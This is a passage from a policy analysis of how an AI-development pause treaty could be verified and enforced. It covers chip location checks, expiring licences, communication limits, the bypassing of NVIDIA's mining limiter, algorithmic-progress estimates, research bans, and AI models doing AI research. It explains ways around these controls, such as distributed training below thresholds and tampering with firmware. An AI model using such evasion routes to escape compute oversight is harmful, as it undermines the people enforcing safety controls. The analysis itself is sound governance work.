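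### Checking where a chip is

Chips could report their own locations. In 2024 Brass and Aarne proposed a method that relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

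If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area where the chip could be.

Rahman argues that location checks on enough chips would let authorities find the sites in a network, and that it would be a warning sign if many chips stopped responding. The second argument is stronger, because inspectors can use signal delay to tell that a chip is in the wrong country, but not to identify the building it is in. An exempt cluster may legally be almost anywhere, so a reply from the right country would not help inspectors determine whether the cluster was part of a network. Location checks are more useful when combined with a register, because they can reveal that a chip has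 left its declared region.

The loss of privacy would depend on who owned the chip. A company reveals little by confirming which country its servers are in, but the same system applied to personal computers would keep a record of roughly where people live and where they take their laptops.

American lawmakers are close to requiring some form of location check on exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it is meant to stop smuggling to China. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a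 century.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on covered chips. A signal that reports a chip's location is only one option. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic inspections instead, which would give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and it is why challenge inspections under the MIRI draft come at short notice.

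The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says staff from NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

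Opponents also worry about lost sales. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that strict export rules on American satellites after 1998 led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. He expects chip buyers to turn to Huawei in the same way. This objection is reasonable against a rule that one country imposes alone, but it would be much weaker against a treaty that China had also signed, because Huawei's chips would need the same controls.

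It is unclear whether the act will exempt gaming cards. The bill as introduced in 2025 identified covered products by their export classification, which included the fastest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090. Negotiators may have narrowed that definition, but they had not published the final text by 4 December. The committee's version applies only to chips that are exported or already abroad, so it would not affect an American who buys a card in a local shop but might affect someone who buys the same card in Germany.

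A second bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), would pay people who report illegal chip exports and place no duties on chip owners. The rewards would cover gaming cards only where exporting them was illegal. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May. A House committee had approved its own version 43–1 a month earlier, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but the full House does not appear to have voted since. If it doesn't vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

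### Licences that expire

Offline licensing would give governments much more control. Under a scheme that Kulp and colleagues described in 2024, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which its owner would have to renew regularly. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because the owner could get a signed file from the authority and load it by hand. If inspectors suspected a site, they could refuse the next renewal without having to find the building.

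A licence could also run out after a set amount of computing. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which small security circuits across the chip subtract each computation from an allowance. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The extra silicon would cost little, although designing and testing the circuits would be expensive.

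An allowance for each chip would not by itself stop distributed training. A licence for 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, would last one H100 about 117 days. A hundred chips, each using up one licence, would together reach the Strict Threshold. The licences would not show that the chips' owners were working together, so the authority would have to detect this some other way. A simple counter also could not distinguish training a model from running one, so a small allowance would restrict legal uses too.

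Licensing would burden small owners more than registration would. A university laboratory would have to keep renewing permission to use equipment it already owned, and a late renewal could interrupt months of work. If the system extended to gaming cards, millions of people would regularly need permission to use their own computers. Whoever issued the licences could also turn off the chips of a political opponent or a whole country. Scher and colleagues mention a milder version for declared clusters, in which new chips would need approval from several countries to keep running. They left it out of their treaty text because they wanted to keep deterrence measures to a minimum.

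### Limits on which chips can communicate

A "fixed set" mechanism restricts fast communication to a group of chips that the authorities have approved in advance. Rahman writes that this would directly block the communication between sites that DiLoCo depends on. That seems mistaken, or at least depends on how low the bandwidth limit is. DiLoCo was designed to work without fast communication, and Rahman finds that sites could pass 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s each. A limit meant to stop people from assembling a supercomputer would be far higher than that.

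A much stricter limit could work in principle. At 1 Mbit/s, a site would need six hours to send the compressed 2.7 GB update for a 100-billion-parameter model, compared with less than four minutes at 100 Mbit/s. That speed would still be enough for a site that only answered questions in text, since even 10,000 words a second takes about half a megabit per second. But a chip sends its data to the computer around it and can't detect whether that computer will save the data, display it or pass it on. Enforcing the limit on the chip would therefore mean slowing all the data it sends, which would make a graphics card useless for most purposes. Enforcing it outside the chip would require the internet limits that Rahman rejects as an extreme burden.

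Fixed sets are better suited to preventing large clusters of gaming cards. A gaming computer usually has only one card, so it doesn't need a fast connection between cards. NVIDIA has already left NVLink, its fast link between chips, off recent gaming cards. A stronger version of this restriction would hardly affect players and would make a warehouse of cards less useful for training, but it would not stop training on cards in many homes linked by slow connections.

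### Why existing chips would escape

On-chip controls would take years to become widespread. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that widespread use would take another four years. On that estimate, a programme that started in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari finds that the controls most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. Scher and colleagues expect that a version able to resist a government trying to cheat discreetly would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. They knew of no significant progress in the year after Aarne and colleagues published their estimate.

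A location check needs a secret key that the owner cannot copy, and a licence needs a part of the chip that the owner cannot bypass. Many current chips lack suitable hardware or firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip), so governments can't simply add these controls with a software update. H100s have counters that record how many operations the chip performs, but engineers designed them for finding faults. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for enforcement because firmware can access them.

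The owner would also have to install the update. Scher and colleagues suggest combining location tracking with security fixes that owners want anyway, but they acknowledge that people could decline both. They are more hopeful about chips that governments already track, which they think could be retrofitted in one to two years. Inspectors could check the work in person. Nobody tracks the exempt chips, so they would have to be registered before they could be retrofitted.

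### NVIDIA's limit on mining

The closest thing to an on-chip control for gaming cards is a limit that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, when people were buying so many graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers couldn't find any in the shops. NVIDIA designed the RTX 3060 to halve its own speed when it detected the calculations used in Ethereum mining. The card's firmware and its driver (the software that operates the card) checked each other to make the limit hard for owners to remove.

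In March 2021, within weeks of the card's release, NVIDIA accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit in many cases. The company fixed the mistake and put stronger versions of the limit on other new cards. By August, miners had software that ran the limited cards at about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and NVIDIA removed the limit a month later.

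The limit lasted about fifteen months against people who only wanted to make money and broke no law by defeating it. A treaty could make tampering a crime, which would deter many owners, and hardware designed for security from the start should resist it longer. But detecting AI training would also be harder. Mining Ethereum was one fixed calculation with an unusual pattern of memory use, whereas training consists mostly of the same kinds of multiplication that games now use to sharpen images. A detector would have to distinguish training from gaming on millions of computers without slowing down the games.

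NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining only on new cards, so cards sold earlier continued to mine at full speed. A treaty would face the same problem for much longer, because gaming cards stay in use for years. The RTX 3060 was still the most common card among Steam users in November 2025, nearly five years after its release. Even if every new gaming card had reliable controls by the early 2030s, many homes would still have unrestricted cards in the second half of that decade.

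## What restricting algorithms would require

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware because even a complete register of chips would not be enough if people kept finding better ways to train models.

### How fast a safe limit shrinks

Suppose sixteen H100-equivalents is the most hardware that governments can safely leave unmonitored today. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year, the safe limit reaches any smaller size after:

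years = ln(16 / smaller size) / ln(yearly factor)

With a factor of three, the limit falls to a single H100 in about 2.5 years. With a factor of 1.5, which Rahman assumed for a pause that only partly stops research, it takes nearly seven years. Published estimates of the factor span a much wider range than 1.5 to 3.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that training had become 22,000 times more efficient over the period. The study covers only initial training, not post-training, which has since become much more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also citing a 2024 study.

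A later estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about twice as high. They combined scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability and found that the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, they estimated how much extra compute helps by itself, using only twelve of Meta's Llama models. A simpler cross-check gave results from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and they considered it unreliable.

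MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses that simpler method. For each of a dozen capability levels, it identifies the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly the minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models can distort them. The paper's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

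A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed both, and the average fell to 44× per year while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter conceded the point but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models for the tests. Even so, their forecasts were similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The author expected someone to match its score within a year using 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter expected it to take 3 × 10^23. An exempt cluster could do the smaller run in under five months, while the original run would take it seven and a half years.

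These high figures measure how fast developers catch up with existing models, which is easier than advancing beyond them. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, and they know the goal is achievable. During a pause, violators could still catch up with models that already existed, but nobody would be building stronger ones for them to copy. The catch-up rate is therefore the right one for estimating when small hardware could match the models of 2026, while the slower rates are more relevant to progress towards superintelligence.

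Two other estimates are below threefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, were able to account for a gain of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of progress on fixed tasks and got about 2.5-fold. The table shows how each rate would affect a limit of sixteen.

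| Yearly factor | Basis | Limit falls to one H100 | Limit falls to one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rahman's assumption for a pause | 6.8 years | 10.7 years |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli | 3.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 3 | The 2024 study | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1 year | 1.6 years |
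| 60 | MIRI, average | 8 months | 13 months |

The drafters chose the limit of sixteen with the training methods of mid-2025 in mind. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, the equivalent limit in autumn 2026 is already down to about four.

Progress is also less smooth than a yearly factor suggests. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. Another advance of that size would reduce a safe limit of sixteen to about two as soon as people learned of it, and the treaty's officials might have no warning. An approach very different from today's might need even less compute. The drafters think much more efficient methods must exist, because people learn from far less data than AI models do.

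### Whether small hardware gets the same gains

Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. They took a small modern model, reversed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of about eight. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few further changes brought the total to a factor of less than 100, compared with 22,000 in the 2024 study.

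Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives an estimated total gain of 3,360-fold. Nearly nine-tenths of this (on a logarithmic scale) came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

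Researchers have concluded that developers with little compute have gained much less from better algorithms than developers with a lot. This offers little reassurance about a treaty that exempts small hardware, because the runs the researchers call small are far smaller than those an exempt cluster can do. They estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade for runs of 10^16 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in less than a second. The same cluster can perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in nine or ten days, so exempt clusters are large enough to get the full benefit of better algorithms.

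Their results also help the treaty, because if better methods help mainly in larger training runs, banning those runs removes much of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues expect that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers might also overlook a good idea because it looks unremarkable in a small test. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and confirm.

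A compute limit would probably slow algorithmic research, but it would not stop it. The transformer's inventors trained their larger 2017 model in three and a half days on eight chips of the time, using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. An exempt cluster could repeat that run in under half an hour, though the inventors must also have run many experiments they didn't publish. In a 2025 paper on the compute requirements of algorithmic innovation, Barnett examined 36 improvements used in two leading models and found that about half would have been possible on eight H100s. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments stop at models with 29 million parameters and cover no methods newer than 2023, so their largest figures are long extrapolations.

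### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- distributed training that would make it possible to build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

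The drafters' notes add that the restrictions could be extended to consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently, if such hardware threatened verification. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

A research division within the coalition's technical body would sort restricted work into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. "Banned" research would have to stop, and governments could not help anyone else do it. The draft's list of forbidden help includes funding, teaching, publishing, hosting and lending chips. The list is this broad because a company in one country might employ a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third.

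The list of approved techniques for declared training runs also helps enforce these restrictions. An unfamiliar method in a run's code would be evidence of restricted research. This test is practical because inspectors only have to recognise what is allowed. But nobody checks the code on an exempt cluster, and researchers can test many ideas far below the monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s could complete ten thousand experiments of 10^18 FLOP each in about a week.

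The line between legal and illegal research would be hard to draw. Hospitals use federated learning, a close relative of DiLoCo, to train models together without sharing patients' records. Decoupled DiLoCo could be used across Google's own data centres or across a network of computers with scattered owners. Officials would have to decide such cases one by one, and a detailed public list of banned topics would show violators which research to look into.

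"Algorithms" may also be too narrow a word for what needs restricting. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* suggests that most of the measured gains may come from better training data. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows for this by counting data selection and generation among the methods used to create frontier models. It leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts, while the MIRI draft would cover improvements in how people use a finished model.

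### Interviews, job records and resident auditors

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them which research is restricted and punishes violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident.

Because governments wouldn't trust each other's agencies, the draft adds international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it, and could track their employment. They could also place auditors permanently inside high-risk organisations. Officials from a researcher's own government may sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct. Their presence protects researchers from foreign pressure, but it would also discourage them from revealing a project their government was hiding.

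Restrictions on algorithms would be more intrusive the more people they covered. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors in the announcements and papers for six leading models. Because several companies publish no such lists, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

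A large government could easily keep track of 5,000 AI researchers and could afford to pay them to do something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills. A similar programme paying each of the 5,000 researchers $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion a year.

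Inspectors would find it much harder to monitor the people whose work is most relevant to small hardware. Start-ups and university groups have done much of the work on training across scattered sites, and a count of staff at leading companies would miss some of them. The drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.

### Methods that are already public

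A research ban would come too late to keep distributed training methods secret. The DiLoCo papers are public, and Prime Intellect has released code for training over the internet. Anyone who has downloaded the papers or code can keep them, and the published methods were enough to train Covenant-72B.

A ban could still stop the methods from improving. Two dozen or so exempt clusters of data-centre chips could probably break the treaty using known methods. Networks of thousands of sites, or of home computers, would depend on solving open problems, such as averaging updates from very many replicas and splitting a model among dozens of homes. Researchers are already making progress on averaging, as in the Mila experiments with different optimisers. Article VIII would therefore do more to prevent violations using consumer devices than violations using small clusters.

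Leading companies also keep many of their best training methods secret. If those methods are a year ahead of the published ones, and training becomes three times as efficient each year, a leak would cut the safe limit from sixteen H100-equivalents to about five. Unlike a stolen chip, a leaked method is available to everyone at once. The treaty would have to keep these methods secret for decades, while many of the people who know them looked for other jobs.

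### Free speech in the United States

American law already restricts some private research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar inventors from disclosing inventions they have tried to patent. Scher and colleagues note that officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on encryption. Export rules can also require an American company to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee.

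Courts have not settled how far the Constitution allows restrictions on algorithms. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which a journalist had put together without access to classified documents. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge blocked publication because the possible harm was so great. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment.

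The disputes over encryption are a closer comparison because they concerned software. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, and publishing a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, sued the government. In 1999 an appeals court ruled two to one that the export licensing rules unlawfully restricted his speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

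The government can still regulate protected speech. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that code does things as well as expressing ideas. The government could make a similar argument about software for secret training networks. It would have more difficulty restricting a paper that explains a training method in words and equations, or a professor who teaches it. A vague rule would be especially vulnerable in court, and the phrase "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is vague. Signing a treaty would not remove the problem, because American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

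Restrictions on conduct would be safer. The government can refuse to fund research, forbid companies to run certain experiments and control the use of large clusters without stopping anybody from publishing. The encryption rules also constrained companies more than they limited the spread of ideas. Programmers around the world shared strong encryption anyway, but for years American companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad.

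### What a partial ban could achieve

The drafters answer doubts about enforcement by arguing that most researchers want to obey the law and keep a respectable job. If governments stopped funding dangerous work and journals stopped publishing it, much of it would end without police involvement. Scientists have sometimes accepted such limits voluntarily, as in 1975, when biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But strong norms do not stop everybody. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies, against a wide scientific consensus. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and few scientists have openly followed him.

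A research ban doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because safe limits shrink at a rate that depends on how much research people do. Tadepalli's equations give a rough idea of the effect, although Tadepalli doesn't apply them to a pause. In that model, efficiency depends on all the research done so far. The research workforce has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about 2.1 times more efficient. If research continued at a constant fraction f of today's level, the gain after t years would be:

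gain = (1 + 0.86 × λ × f^λ × t)^(1.07/λ)

Lambda (λ) is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The table shows the time needed for a 16-fold gain, which would be enough to reduce the safe limit from sixteen H100s to one.

| Research during the pause | No duplication (λ = 1) | Much duplication (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 3 years | 3 years |
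| Stays at today's level | 14 years | 6 years |
| Falls to a quarter | 57 years | 12 years |
| Falls to a tenth | 144 years | 20 years |

On these figures, merely stopping the growth of research would at least double the time, and a ban that removed nine-tenths of research would add decades. Rahman's assumption of 1.5-fold progress a year would then be pessimistic for a reasonably effective ban.

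The longest times deserve little confidence. The model assumes smooth progress, so it leaves out breakthroughs like the transformer. Tadepalli's range for the effect of research on efficiency is also wide. At the upper end, cutting research to a tenth would delay a 16-fold gain by about 23 years instead of 144, even without duplication. The calculation also counts only human researchers.

### When AI models do the research

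The MIRI draft limits the training of new models but allows existing ones to keep running because, according to its notes, they did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence just by running, as of August 2025. If these models could do useful AI research, a treaty could fail even if it restricted every human researcher.

That assumption looks weaker a year later. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

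Both companies measured their own products, and both have an interest in impressive results. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. As Tadepalli explains, Anthropic's staff sorted the company's research into 378 kinds of task but published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks the model leads. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026), more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. Leading a task is different from having a good idea, and neither figure shows how much faster training methods are improving.

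Tadepalli asks whether AI research could speed itself up indefinitely with no extra chips or people. Models would have to take over research tasks quickly enough and also get more done with each unit of computing. Recent trends suggest that models are taking over tasks fast enough, but that their efficiency gains are borderline. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli stresses that this figure only reflects how uncertain the published estimates are and is not a probability.

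Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an acceleration is possible, limits on hardware would no longer hold back AI and existing safeguards could quickly become inadequate. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training each new generation of models. A pause restricts the largest training runs, so it would interrupt the cycle in which better models help build still better ones. As with human research, a lot depends on whether small experiments are enough to discover large improvements.

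AI systems that can do research would weaken the case for a partial ban even without a runaway acceleration. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3. At 5% of their rated speed, they could generate about 21,000 tokens a second, enough to run about 400 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. Four hundred mediocre assistants may contribute less than one good scientist, but with a much better model, a single exempt cluster could do the work of a large laboratory. Interviews and job-change reports required of human researchers would not cover that work.

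The models that Anthropic and OpenAI use for research run mainly in large data centres, which the treaty would monitor. Scher and colleagues note that AI companies already check whether customers are trying to make biological weapons, and inspectors could require the companies to check for AI research in a similar way. Scher and colleagues don't know how reliable such checks would be.

Downloaded models are harder to control. Open models were about four months behind, so those available in August 2026 were roughly as capable as Anthropic's in April, when Claude probably did well below 26% of the company's research. A treaty signed that August might have left fairly weak research assistants in private hands, but they would be stronger with each month of delay. To stop people from using them for banned research, governments would have to monitor what people ask the models on their own machines,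 which is the kind of surveillance the exemption was supposed to avoid.
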